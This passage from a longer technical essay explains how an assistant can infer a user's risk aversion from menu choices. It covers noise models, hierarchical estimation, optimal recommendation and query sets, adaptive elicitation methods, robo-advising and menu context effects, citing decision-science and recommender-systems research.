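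Contextual utility doesn't always prevent the fault. Wilcox's proof covers pairs of lotteries over the same three payoffs, in which one lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Apesteguia and Ballester found a pair with five payoffs, from 0 to 100, for which the model gives someone with an α of 0.1 a higher chance of taking the riskier lottery than someone with an α of 0.3.

The logit on certainty equivalents is also partly safe. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) shows that when one of two options is a sure amount, the predicted chance of choosing the risky one falls as risk aversion rises. With two risky options and power utility, this pattern can fail badly, even on some lotteries that experimenters commonly use. On the A, B, C menu, the failure is too small to matter. The predicted chance of A drops to about 1.0 percent near α =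 0.3 and then rises to no more than 1.7 percent, however cautious the user is.

Keffert and Schweizer also think the critics' requirement is too strict. Suppose we add a small fair gamble to only the best outcome of a lottery. Every risk-averse person prefers the original, but someone who is extremely risk averse cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is the same in both versions. She is nearly indifferent, so it seems reasonable for a model to predict that she will choose nearly at random. A random preference model can't predict this because it doesn't account for how strong a preference is. Keffert and Schweizer blame the pair of lotteries, which they consider a poor test of risk aversion. They instead propose a logit based on how much money must be added to an option to make it as good as the best one.

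This seems right about those lotteries, but it doesn't justify using the logit on expected utility, which Keffert and Schweizer also reject. Using the same Danish data, they found that its estimates for individuals fell in a narrow range when the model gave everyone the same sensitivity. As a precaution, an assistant can calculate the predicted choice probabilities over the whole range of α before it shows a menu, and check that they move in the right direction.

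### Errors that look like risk preferences

Careless choices can look like a risk preference even under a model without the monotonicity fault, because random errors don't cancel out when the user's best option is at one end of the menu. On the A, B, C menu, a risk-neutral user's best option is A, the riskiest, so any mistake she makes will be towards safety. A user with an α of 0.2 should pick C, the safest, so any mistake will make her look bolder than she is.

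Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, used this to produce opposite errors on purpose. They gave a large sample of Danish adults two price lists, each with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery at even odds. On one list the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 kroner and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices on this list before switching. If she instead picks at random on a share e of the rows, she makes an average of

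2 × (1 − e/2) + 8 × e/2 = 2 + 3e

safe choices. The second list had slightly different payoffs, so that a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices. The same calculation for someone with an α of 0.5 gives:

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2 + 3e | 5 |
| α = 0.5 | 5 | 7 − 2e |

Errors move everyone's number of safe choices towards five out of ten. This can make people in this range of α look more cautious than they are on the first list and bolder than they are on the second.

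The participants had also taken an intelligence test. Among the 905 people in the analysis who completed both lists, those with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.12) and more on the second (0.08). These correlations are small, but the same people can't be both less and more risk averse than others. Andersson and colleagues then fitted a contextual utility model to both lists together. When they assumed that everyone was equally error-prone, higher scores went with lower risk aversion. When they let the amount of error vary with test scores, age, education and other characteristics, the scores were related only to error. Older participants also turned out to be slightly less risk averse, which the simpler model hadn't shown because it didn't separate their more erratic choices from their risk preferences.

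Other researchers disagree about how far this explains earlier findings on intelligence and risk. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, pooled 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk aversion. They attribute the apparent associations to tasks in which errors look like a particular risk preference. For example, if the riskier option has the higher expected value in seven out of ten choices, a risk-neutral person picks the safe option three times, while someone who answers at random picks it about five times and looks risk averse. Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, pooled 97 studies of choices about gains, with more than 90,000 participants, and found a weak tendency for people with higher ability to be less risk averse. Lilleholt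 also examined whether features of the tasks, including the share of choices that could indicate risk aversion, changed the result, but none did so consistently across gains, losses and mixed gambles.

The Danish experiment is better evidence on the mechanism than either meta-analysis, because it changed the list and kept the people the same. Its implications for an assistant don't depend on intelligence, since a user who is tired or reading on a small screen will make more errors than one who compares the options carefully. The assistant therefore needs a separate sensitivity for each user, perhaps even for each situation, and menus on which the user's best option is sometimes nearer the safe end and sometimes nearer the risky end. Andersson and colleagues recommend both, because a balanced set of questions reduces the bias but may not remove it. They also point out that errors can't be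 estimated from a single decision, which is all an assistant has after a user's first booking.

### Choosing the wrong value formula

Besides allowing for errors in the choices, the assistant has to assume how the user values an uncertain option. Tung and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption is wrong by simulating a robot moving among pedestrians. They simulated each of seven possible actions in a scene 50 times and recorded features such as progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some valued them by expected utility and others by cumulative prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's published parameters or with stronger ones under which losses count three times as much as gains. Two learners estimated preferences from these comparisons, both using the logit for two options,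 which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley–Terry model. One used expected utility, while the other used prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with how much the user cared about each feature.

Tung and colleagues measured regret in scenes the learners had not seen. Regret was the difference in value between the action the simulated user would choose and the action the learner chose for that user. When the users followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons. The expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher, because more data couldn't correct its wrong formula. Tung and colleagues suggest that this learner accounted for the simulated users' aversion to rare collisions by distorting its estimate of what they cared about. When the users followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because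 the prospect-theory learner had to estimate parameters it didn't need.

No human subjects have taken part yet. The prospect-theory learner also had an advantage it wouldn't have with real people, because its own formula generated the data. After a handful of choices, an assistant may do better with the simpler formula, even if that formula doesn't describe the user exactly.

### Learning from other users

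The equal priors in the logit example were arbitrary. An assistant with many users can instead start from what it knows about the others. If it believed that 20 percent of people had an α of 0.3, 60 percent had an α of 0.6 and 20 percent were risk neutral, seeing a user choose B would raise the probability that their α is 0.6 from 60 to 80 percent. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, because the choice only changes the odds of an α of 0.6 against 0.3 from 3:1 to 4:1.

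A hierarchical model estimates the population and the individuals together. It assumes that each user's α and sensitivity come from a distribution across all users, and it uses everyone's choices to estimate the average and the spread of that distribution. Each person's estimate is then a compromise between her own choices and the population average. As a simplified example, suppose α averages 0.6 in the population with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each choice is like a measurement of the user's α with an error of 0.4. After n choices, the weight on her own data is

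n × 0.2² / (n × 0.2² + 0.4²) = n / (n + 4)

If a user's own choices point to an α of 0.2, the assistant's estimate is 0.52 after one choice, 0.40 after four and 0.28 after sixteen. One unusually cautious choice therefore doesn't make the assistant treat her as extremely cautious, but if she is consistently cautious, the estimate takes many choices to reflect it.

Wilcox took a similar approach with 80 people who each made well over 100 choices, estimating how preferences and sensitivities varied among them instead of fitting each person separately. Wilcox's simulations had shown that, even with that many choices per person, separate estimates could give very misleading comparisons of how well different models predict new choices. An assistant with five bookings from a user has far less data, so it can hardly do without some information about other people.

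That information has to come from similar decisions. Andersson and colleagues estimated an average α of about 0.75 in their sample of Danish adults. They note that an earlier study of randomly sampled Danes found an average of about 0.3. The earlier study, whose data Apesteguia and Ballester re-analysed, offered prizes of up to 4,500 kroner, compared with 220 in the later one. The stakes may not fully explain the difference, but an assistant that took its prior from one study and applied it to the other's participants would start far from most of their preferences. The shape of the distribution matters too. In the US surveys where about half of respondents were loss tolerant, an assistant that assumed a single cluster around an average could wrongly place many users between two groups.

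### Predicting choices on new menus

The most useful test of an estimate is whether it predicts choices that the assistant didn't use to produce it. Counting correct predictions doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Suppose a user picks B 60 percent of the time, and one model gives B a probability of 0.6 while another gives it 0.9. Both models predict B, so both are right 60 percent of the time. But the second model's probability is far too high, and an assistant that relied on it might stop asking the user.

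A common way to penalise this is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever the user did. If the only question is whether she picks B, the averages are:

- with a probability of 0.6: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67
- with a probability of 0.9: 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98

A score closer to zero is better, and in the long run no other probability scores better than the true frequency. The assistant can also group its past predictions by probability and check whether users picked an option about 60 percent of the time when it gave that option a probability of 0.6.

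The menus used to test an estimate should differ from those used to make it, because a model can reproduce a user's habits on familiar menus without having learned anything about her attitude to risk. Wilcox's comparison used data from an experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme. Wilcox fitted each model to choices from menus whose lotteries paid £0, £10 or £20 and menus whose lotteries paid £0, £10 or £30, then used it to predict choices from menus whose lotteries paid £10, £20 or £30. The probabilities were the same throughout, but participants chose the safer lottery 76 percent of the time on the menus used for fitting and only 38 percent of the time on the new ones. A model that had learned only that they usually play safe would therefore have been wrong about most of the new choices.

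Contextual utility predicted the new choices significantly better than the ordinary logit or a random preference model. Apesteguia and Ballester's proof that random preference models never have the monotonicity fault still holds, but this result, from one data set, shows that a model with that guarantee won't necessarily predict people's choices best.

The comparison also suggests that designers should put more effort into the noise model than the theory of risk if their assistant will face new menus. On the menus used for fitting, switching from expected utility to a rank-dependent theory improved the total log score by 107 points under contextual utility, while the choice of noise model made a difference of at most 51, leaving out one model that fitted badly throughout. On new menus, the rank-dependent theory added at most 21 points, while the choice of noise model made a difference of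 up to 113. Designers who tested their assistant only on the menus used for fitting would have wrongly concluded that the theory of risk mattered more on new menus too.

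## Which options should the assistant show, and how often should it ask?

Even with a good choice model, an assistant learns almost nothing about a traveller's attitude to risk by showing her three nearly identical itineraries. If it shows a very wide range to learn more, it may fill some of the list with itineraries she would never take. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploitation (serving the user well now) and exploration (learning something that helps later). The two goals conflict much less than one might expect when the user picks one option from a menu.

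### Two ways to value a menu

Suppose the three types of user from the previous section, with α of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, are equally likely. The most cautious type values options A, B and C at $0.05, $3.84 and $4.00, the middle type at $2.15, $4.58 and $4.00, and the risk-neutral type at $10.00, $5.50 and $4.00. If the assistant has to choose without asking, B is best, with an average value of $4.64.

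If the assistant shows a menu S and the user gets whatever she picks, the menu's value is its expected utility of selection:

EUS(S) = Σ_i P(i) × E[V_i | she picks i]

P(i) is the probability that she picks option i, and the second term is the average value of i to the types who would pick it. On a menu of A and B, the two cautious types pick B and the risk-neutral type picks A, so the average across the three types is (3.84 + 4.58 + 10.00) / 3 = $6.14.

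The assistant could also treat the menu purely as a question. It would note her pick, update its beliefs and then recommend the best option it knows of, whether or not that option was on the menu. The menu's value is then its expected posterior utility:

EPU(S) = Σ_i P(i) × max_j E[V_j | she picks i]

The expected value of information is this amount minus the $4.64 that the assistant could achieve without asking. These are the values of each menu when users make no mistakes:

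| Menu | Value of her pick | Value of the recommendation after her pick | Information about her type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | $6.14 | $6.14 | 0.92 bits |
| A, C | $6.00 | $6.14 | 0.92 bits |
| B, C | $4.69 | $5.38 | 0.92 bits |
| A, B, C | $6.19 | $6.19 | 1.58 bits |

Offering A and C is as informative as offering A and B, because either pair separates the risk-neutral type from the other two. But A and C are worse as a recommendation, because the middle type can't pick B.

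The last column measures how much the assistant's uncertainty about the type falls, with one bit for each halving of the possibilities. All three pairs score the same, since each separates one type from the other two. Yet the answer to B against C leads to a much worse recommendation, because it leaves the assistant guessing between the middle type and the risk-neutral type, who want very different things. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, object to choosing questions by information alone because often only a small part of the information affects the decision. Likewise, the three-option menu identifies the type completely but improves the recommendation by only 5 cents compared with A and B.

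All these averages assume that a dollar is worth the same to each type, and users' choices aren't enough to confirm that. Replacing B with C gains the most cautious type 16 cents and loses the middle type 58, so A and C would be the better pair to recommend if a dollar mattered nearly four times as much to the most cautious type as to the middle type. Rescaling each type's values so that the worst of the three options counts as 0 and the best as 1 leaves A and B in first place. The result is therefore fairly robust, but a designer should check this whenever one type's large gains dominate the average.

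### The best recommendation is also a best question

In the table, the best pair to recommend is also a best pair to ask about. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) that this is always true when users make no mistakes. Their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), gives the full argument and extends it to several kinds of error. The theorem holds for menus of any fixed size, any prior and any formula for utility, so it covers users with different attitudes to risk.

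The proof starts from any menu S that the assistant might use as a question. For each option the user could pick, the assistant works out what it would recommend afterwards, and it collects these recommendations in a new menu, S′. If it uses S as a question, the user ends up with the item on S′ that the assistant assigns to her answer. If it shows her S′ directly, she can choose among those items herself, and she will do at least as well. So

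EUS(S′) ≥ EPU(S)

For any menu, the value as a question is also at least the value as a recommendation, because the assistant can always recommend exactly what she picked. Now let S* be the best menu to recommend. Then

EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*) ≥ EUS(S′) ≥ EPU(S)

and no other menu of that size can be a better question than S*.

The assistant can also improve a menu by repeating the replacement step. Suppose it starts with B and C. If the user picks C, she must be the most cautious type, and C is the best recommendation. If she picks B, she is one of the other two types, and A has the highest average value. The new menu is therefore A and C. If she picks A from that menu, the best recommendation is A, and if she picks C, it is B. The next menu is A and B, which stays the same if the step is repeated. Viappiani and Boutilier call this method query iteration. It can stop at a menu that isn't the best,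 so the starting menu matters.

When the menu is optimal and the user makes no mistakes, the option she picks is also the one the assistant would recommend after seeing her pick, so the assistant can book it. The assistant also gains nothing by inventing options to improve the question, because it can always ask an equally good question using real ones. This fits the advice of Clatterbuck and colleagues to avoid hypothetical lotteries.

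The theorem doesn't justify the usual top-three list, which shows the options with the highest individual average scores. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with two types of laptop buyer, one who cares only about speed and one who cares only about battery life. Two balanced laptops have the highest average scores, 0.55 each, while a very fast one and one with very long battery life score 0.525 each. A menu of the two balanced laptops is worth only 0.6, because neither buyer gets much of what she wants, while a menu of the two extreme laptops is worth 1.0. A travel assistant would make the same mistake if it filled its shortlist with three moderately risky connections because it didn't know whether the user was cautious or bold.

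### What changes when users make mistakes

Viappiani and Boutilier consider two models of user error. In the first, the user has the same small chance of picking each option that isn't her best, however bad it is. The theorem still holds exactly, provided the assistant may also show fewer than the maximum number of options. In the second, she follows the logit model from the previous section, and the best recommendation is only guaranteed to be a nearly optimal question.

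When two options differ in value by z, the logit user chooses the worse one, and so loses z, with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λz)), where λ is her sensitivity. Larger mistakes are therefore less likely. The expected loss peaks at about 0.28/λ, when z is about 1.28/λ. For a menu of k options, the largest possible expected loss is W/λ, where W satisfies W × exp(W) = (k − 1)/e. The value of the best menu as a recommendation is at most this much below the value of the best question.

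At a sensitivity of 1 per dollar, the limit is 28 cents for pairs and 46 cents for menus of three. A difference of 28 cents is small for this user, since she would pick the worse of two options that differed by that much 43 percent of the time. The gap is even smaller in the running example, where the best menu to recommend is A and B, worth $6.03, and the best question is A, B and C, worth $6.06.

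The errors also make the larger menu slightly worse as a recommendation, at $6.02, although it was better when users made no mistakes. C helps the most cautious type a little, but it gives the middle type another option to choose by mistake. Viappiani and Boutilier found a similar pattern in simulations with a database of 187 student apartments. When simulated users made logit errors, the menus from one method improved as they grew to eight options, then slowly got worse as they grew further.

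A user's sensitivity has an even larger effect on whether it is worth asking her. Her choice between A and B is worth $1.50 to the assistant if she makes no mistakes and $1.39 at a sensitivity of 1. At a sensitivity of 0.1 it is worth 5 cents, because the assistant can learn little about her type from her choice. An assistant that assumes reliable answers will therefore ask erratic users many questions that hardly improve its recommendations.

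### Building a menu from a large catalogue

With only three options in total, the assistant can compare every possible menu, but 187 apartments make more than a million menus of three. In Viappiani and Boutilier's tests, an exhaustive search for the best menu took 98 seconds, while a greedy method took 0.07 seconds. The greedy method starts with the option that has the highest average value, then repeatedly adds whichever option most raises the value of the whole menu. In the running example, it chooses B and then A, which is the best pair.

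It doesn't always do so well. With the laptops it starts with a balanced one and then adds an extreme one, for a value of 0.8, when 1.0 was possible. But it can never do much worse than that. The benefit of adding a given option can only shrink as the menu grows, and this guarantees the greedy menu at least a share

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible value. That is 75 percent for pairs, 70 percent for menus of three, and never below 63 percent however large the menu. The guarantee applies both to the menu as a recommendation and to the menu as a question. It requires users who make no mistakes. With the constant chance of error, a randomised version of the method guarantees only about 37 percent on average. With logit errors, the assistant can build the menu as if there were none and subtract the loss from the previous subsection.

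These are worst cases, and in the simulations the greedy method did almost as well as the exhaustive search. With pairs and no errors, both found the simulated user's favourite apartment after about 10 to 15 questions. With menus of three and logit errors, the greedy method took about 5 questions with fairly reliable users and 12 with less reliable ones. On a database of 506 houses, high noise sometimes left the greedy method stuck on a house that wasn't the user's favourite, and query iteration did better. The simulated users had preferences about rent, size and location, and Viappiani and Boutilier leave the study of users with particular attitudes to risk for future work.

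A flight search can return a very large number of options. To find the most valuable question, Vendrov and colleagues have the computer adjust the features of imaginary items, then replace each one with the most similar real item. They also ask users to compare items on only a few features, which suits a voice assistant that can't read out three complete itineraries.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies the expected utility of selection to cases where an automated system has refused someone something, such as a loan. The program shows the person two to four plans for reversing the decision and learns from their choice how hard each step would be for them. After a few questions, its plans required up to 50 percent less effort from the user than plans that ignored individual preferences. People face such decisions,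 like those about many medical treatments, only a few times in their lives, so an assistant can't rely on past behaviour instead of asking.

### Adaptive questions about risk

Researchers measuring risk preferences need accurate parameters for each person and, unlike the assistant, don't have to book anything, so it makes sense for them to choose the questions that reveal the most. Two methods do this by adapting each question to the earlier answers.

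*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) introduced DEEP, a method that estimates three parameters of prospect theory: the curvature of value, probability weighting and loss aversion. After each choice between two gambles, DEEP finds the most likely combination of parameters so far. For every remaining pair of gambles, it then calculates how sharply the probability would peak around that combination after each possible answer. DEEP asks about the pair with the sharpest expected peak, measured by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, because a sharper peak means less uncertainty about the three parameters together.

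The computer can do this work before anyone takes part. With 16 questions and two possible answers to each, there are 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 points at which DEEP has to choose a question, and Toubia and colleagues stored all of those choices in a table. After participants answer the questions, a hierarchical model like the one described in the previous section estimates everyone's parameters together, along with the amount of error.

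In an online experiment, 125 people answered DEEP's 16 questions and 128 others gave their switching points on three fixed price lists, with 14, 14 and 7 rows. Everyone had first stated the most they would pay for each of eight other gambles. DEEP predicted these amounts significantly more accurately than the lists did, and each method took about three minutes. This is a fairly demanding test, because naming a price is different from choosing between gambles. However, DEEP's advantage may not come from its adaptive questions alone, because it also uses hierarchical estimation.

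*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop. DOSE starts with a model of preferences and a prior over its parameters, asks the question expected to give the most information, updates the prior and repeats. An early 2010 version measured information by how far an answer was expected to move the probabilities, and it allowed each parameter only a limited number of values, such as ten. DEEP allows any value within a range, but it scores a question only by its effect near the most likely combination of parameter values, so it could fail to select a question that distinguishes between two quite different explanations of the same answers.

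In simulations, DOSE's estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative US survey of 2,000 people with real money at stake, its estimates were also more accurate and more stable over time, and people finished sooner. The US surveys in which about half of respondents were loss tolerant also used DOSE, with sequences of 10 and 20 questions.

Chapman and colleagues also report a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods show, and they attribute this to smaller measurement error. This is evidence against the view, discussed in the previous section, that errors create the relationship, but it doesn't rule it out.

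An assistant could use either method when a user signs up, though 10 to 20 lottery questions are a lot for someone booking a flight. Adaptive questions also give people a reason to answer strategically. If a user notices that cautious answers lead to cheaper refundable tickets on the next menu, she may act more cautious than she is. Designers can allow for this by including strategic users among the possible user types in the assistant's model.

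### A robo-adviser that pays for each question

The discussion so far has ignored the time users spend answering questions. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) studies an automated investment adviser that must decide each month whether a question is worth the investor's time. Robo-advising firms usually rely on questionnaires, but the paper cites an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated assessments of the same investor. Its adviser learns from the investor's portfolio choices instead.

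In their model, the market is in one of several states, such as low, medium or high volatility. The investor has a separate level of risk aversion, θ, in each state, because people tend to take more risk when markets have done well. A portfolio is worth its expected return minus θ times the variance of the return, so a higher θ means more caution, unlike a higher α. The adviser knows how the portfolios behave in each state but doesn't know θ. Each month it can choose a portfolio itself or ask the investor to choose one. κ measures the time and effort that choosing takes her.

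When the adviser asks, the investor chooses what share w of her money to put into stocks. If stocks are expected to return μ with a standard deviation of σ, and a safe asset returns r, the best share is

w = (μ − r) / (2θσ²)

The adviser can solve this for θ. In the medium state, stocks return 0.875 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4 percent, and the safe asset returns 0.2 percent, so an investor's choice to put half her money into stocks implies a θ of about 4.2. Because she can choose almost any share, one choice gives an exact value for θ, whereas a pick from a short menu gives only a range.

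She also makes mistakes, because each time the adviser asks, she acts on a θ that varies randomly around her true one, much as in the random preference model. In the main simulation, the θ she acts on can be up to 3 above or below her true θ. An investor whose true θ is 5.2 should hold 41 percent in stocks in the medium state, but she might choose anything from 26 to 96 percent.

The adviser asks one question in each of the first C months it spends in a market state and averages the implied values of θ. After that, it never asks in that state again and acts on what Alsabah and colleagues call a stale estimate. With three states and C = 5, it asks at most 15 questions, though the market may take years to reach one of the states for the first time.

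Alsabah and colleagues prove that this adviser soon does almost as well as one that knew θ from the start. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, its expected result over the next τ months is within ε of the best possible, in all but a number of months of the order of

(τ² × r_max × ΣC(s) / ε) × ln(1/δ)

where r_max is the largest possible monthly reward and ΣC(s) is the total number of questions over all states. The adviser can do badly only if the market is likely to move into a state that it hasn't finished learning about. But each month in such a state uses up one of a limited number of questions, so this can't go on for long. The bound is tighter than the usual ones for this kind of learning problem, because a small investor's trades don't affect which state the market enters next.

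The number of questions that the theorem requires is another matter. Alsabah and colleagues show that

1 + 4s² / (δg²)

questions in a state are enough to find the right θ with probability 1 − δ, where s² is the variance of the investor's mistakes and g is the spacing between possible values of θ. In the simulation, g is 0.1. For the investor with a θ of 5.2, s² is 3.1, and the formula gives about 24,800 questions for a 95 percent chance of finding the exact value. Alsabah and colleagues call this kind of limit very conservative, because it has to hold for any pattern of mistakes. With the evenly spread mistakes in the simulation, about 4,800 questions would be enough, which is still 400 years of asking every month. Yet with only five questions per state, the simulated adviser came close to the ideal result within two years.

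This is because a roughly correct θ is good enough. Alsabah and colleagues assume that an investor has $37,500 with the adviser and that choosing a portfolio takes an hour of her time, worth $29.51. If our investor chose for herself in the medium state, her mistakes would cost her about $12 a month on average. The average of five answers is usually within 1 of her true θ, and acting on it costs her less than $2 a month.

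This explains the claim that the adviser can do better than an investor who chooses for herself. In the simulations it did so even when choosing a portfolio had no cost for her, because it averaged out her mistakes. When choosing had its normal cost, an adviser whose investor made large mistakes did better than an investor who chose for herself without mistakes.

These results involved no real investors, and they depend heavily on how the model defines a mistake. It assumes that the investor is right on average, so it counts any departure from her average as an error, even in a month when she had good reason to be careful. If she consistently took more risk than was good for her, the adviser would copy her. Alsabah and colleagues write that the model extends easily to such cases, but the adviser would need to know the size of the bias, which it can't learn from her choices alone. The comparison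 also assumes that an investor without the adviser chooses a new portfolio every month and spends time on each choice. A real investor could choose once and leave her money alone for a year, which would remove most of the time saved by using the adviser.

### When another question is worth its cost

Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that there is no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, while Alsabah and colleagues build their model around one. The two results are compatible because they are about different decisions. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem assumes that the assistant always shows a menu and that reading it costs nothing, so the assistant only decides what to put on it. Alsabah and colleagues' robo-adviser offers the same full range of portfolios whenever it asks, so it only decides whether to ask. An assistant that books travel has to make both decisions. It can use the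 theorem to choose the menu, then show it only if the expected value of information is higher than the cost of the user's time. In the running example, asking the user to choose between A and B is worth $1.50 if she makes no mistakes. If she picks B, asking her to choose between B and C is then worth only 8 cents.

The theorem also covers only the next question, so an assistant that relies on it can stop asking too early. Suppose a user with a sensitivity of 1 picks B from the A, B, C menu. The assistant then gives the three types probabilities of 0.425, 0.565 and 0.010, as the previous section showed, and its best recommendation is B. No single further pick from any menu of these options would change that recommendation. Even if she picked A over B, B would still have the higher average value. The expected value of information is exactly zero, so an assistant that went by it would never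 ask her about risk again. Two picks of A in a row would change the recommendation, but a calculation limited to the next pick leaves out that possibility. If she is risk neutral, she loses $4.50 on every such booking.

Planning the whole sequence of questions would avoid this, but the calculation is usually far too large. The robo-adviser uses a cruder solution, a fixed quota of questions. One misleading answer can't make it stop early, but it also keeps asking when the answers already agree.

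A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how large the quota should be. Suppose that acting on the average of n answers costs the user a/n dollars per decision, because averages get more accurate as n grows. If the assistant will use the estimate for M decisions and each question costs κ, the total cost is

κn + aM/n

which is lowest at n = √(aM/κ). For the investor with a θ of 5.2, a is about $6 and κ about $30. If the market spends 40 months in the medium state, n is √8, or about three questions. An estimate that the assistant will use four times as often justifies only twice as many questions. Higher stakes raise a, so a patient facing a single major treatment decision may reasonably get more questions than a frequent flyer.

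Both this calculation and the robo-adviser assume that the user's preference stays the same. If an investor became more cautious after losing her job, the robo-adviser would never detect the change. An assistant that serves someone for years should ask again occasionally, even when its estimate looks precise.

Both models also assume that the options shown don't change the user's preferences. The investor's θ depends on the state of the market but not on which portfolios she sees. In the logit model, adding C to a menu of A and B can't change how often a user picks A relative to B. A context effect would violate this assumption, for example if adding C made B more attractive by making it the middle option. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while choosing, but their theorem treats preferences as fixed before the menu appears.

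## How much do the options on display change what people choose?

Similar people can look bold or extremely cautious depending on which options they see together. *Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) showed this with 91 students at the University of Warwick. Each student chose one lottery from a printed list and then played it for money. The full list had ten lotteries, from a 50 percent chance of £50 to a 95 percent chance of £5, with the chance rising by five percentage points and the prize falling by £5 at each step. One group saw the whole list, another saw only the riskier half, and the rest saw only the safer half.

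| Lottery | Full list | Riskier half | Safer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £50 | 8 | 10 | – |
| 55% chance of £45 | 0 | 3 | – |
| 60% chance of £40 | 0 | 9 | – |
| 65% chance of £35 | 3 | 4 | – |
| 70% chance of £30 | 3 | 5 | – |
| 75% chance of £25 | 6 | – | 8 |
| 80% chance of £20 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 85% chance of £15 | 1 | – | 8 |
| 90% chance of £10 | 5 | – | 9 |
| 95% chance of £5 | 1 | – | 3 |
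| Total | 30 | 31 | 30 |

If these students had fixed preferences, anyone shown the riskier half who wanted a safer lottery than it offered would have chosen its safest one, the 70 percent chance of £30. In the full-list group, 19 of 30 chose that lottery or a safer one, but only 5 of 31 in the riskier-half group chose it (p = 0.0002). The riskiest lottery in the safer half was the 75 percent chance of £25. In the full-list group, 20 of 30 chose that lottery or a riskier one, but only 8 of 30 in the safer-half group chose it (p = 0.003).

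Stewart and colleagues also compared how choices in the two halves were distributed across the five positions, from the riskiest option to the safest. The distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.58), so they found no evidence that the actual level of risk mattered. But with 61 people, the test could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

### What an assistant would conclude

The table of choices can be used to work out what an assistant would infer about α, although Stewart and colleagues did not do this calculation themselves. For a user with utility x^α, a chance p of winning 100 × (1 − p) pounds has an expected utility of p × [100 × (1 − p)]^α. This is highest at

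p = 1 / (1 + α)

so each chance of winning on the list corresponds to a narrow range of α. The last two columns below assume that everyone had the same preferences as the full-list group and took the nearest lottery available.

| Menu | Median choice | Implied α | Median with fixed preferences | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 75% | 0.29 to 0.38 | 75% | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| Riskier half | 60% | 0.60 to 0.74 | 70% | below 0.48 |
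| Safer half | 85% | 0.14 to 0.21 | 75% | above 0.29 |

The three ranges don't overlap, though they would have been compatible if people's preferences were fixed. The median person in the riskier-half group would value a coin toss for £100 at £31 to £39, while the median person in the safer-half group would value it at less than £4.

The size of such an effect can be expressed as a context weight, w, the share of a choice that comes from the position of the menu rather than the user's own ideal level of risk:

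choice = (1 − w) × ideal + w × middle of the menu

The assistant can estimate w from someone's choices on two menus by dividing the difference between the choices by the difference between the middles of the menus. Here both differences are 25 percentage points (60 to 85), so w is 1. Fixed preferences would have given 5/25, or 0.2, rather than 0, because even someone with a firm ideal has to choose something else when her favourite isn't on the menu. At w = 1, the ideal drops out of the formula, so the assistant can't recover it from any number of choices.

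However, these students may not have thought hard about their choices. Stewart and colleagues put the winnings at up to £2, and the exchange rate they give would turn even a £50 prize into 10 pence. The students took the safest of five options 16 percent of the time and one of the safest six out of ten 63 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 20 and 60 percent. This experiment therefore can't distinguish people who judge risk by comparison from people who don't much care which lottery they get.

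### Putting a value on a lottery

In other experiments, Stewart and colleagues asked people for certainty equivalents. Sixteen students valued 20 lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of £400, by choosing the closest of four sure amounts. Another group had valued the lotteries without any options to choose from. The four amounts were all below that group's average value for half the students and all above it for the other half.

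A student who valued a lottery at more than this average should pick the highest amount when shown the low options, and one who valued it at less should pick the lowest amount when shown the high options. Since every student fits at least one of these descriptions, the shares picking these two amounts should add up to at least 100 percent, but students picked each one significantly less than half the time. *Relativistic financial decisions* (Vlaev, Chater and Stewart, 2007) gives an example from this work. When the options for the value of an even chance of £200 ran from £40 to £70, the most popular choice was £60, and when they ran from £90 to £120, it was £100.

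The effect was weaker when the same person saw both low and high sets, perhaps because people tried to be consistent. It persisted when Stewart and colleagues doubled the spacing between the amounts, and when they tested 60 professionals at a conference.

The effect also persisted when participants had an incentive to answer truthfully. The design followed the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Participants picked one of four ways to divide a sum into a sure amount and a lottery prize, knowing that another person would take the better part. If they assumed the other person felt the same way about risk, their best strategy was to pick the division whose two parts they valued equally. They spent 30 to 60 minutes on the task and could win up to £4, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation here.

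In *Choice set options affect the valuation of risky prospects*, Reimers, Stewart and Chater addressed another possible objection, that the options were too far from what some people wanted. Thirty students first valued 16 lotteries freely. A computer then offered each student sets of four amounts, either just above (a high set) or just below (a low set) what their earlier answers implied. Students picked one of the three lowest amounts in the low sets 56 percent of the time. Anyone who did so should pick the lowest amount in a high set, but students did this only 36 percent of the time.

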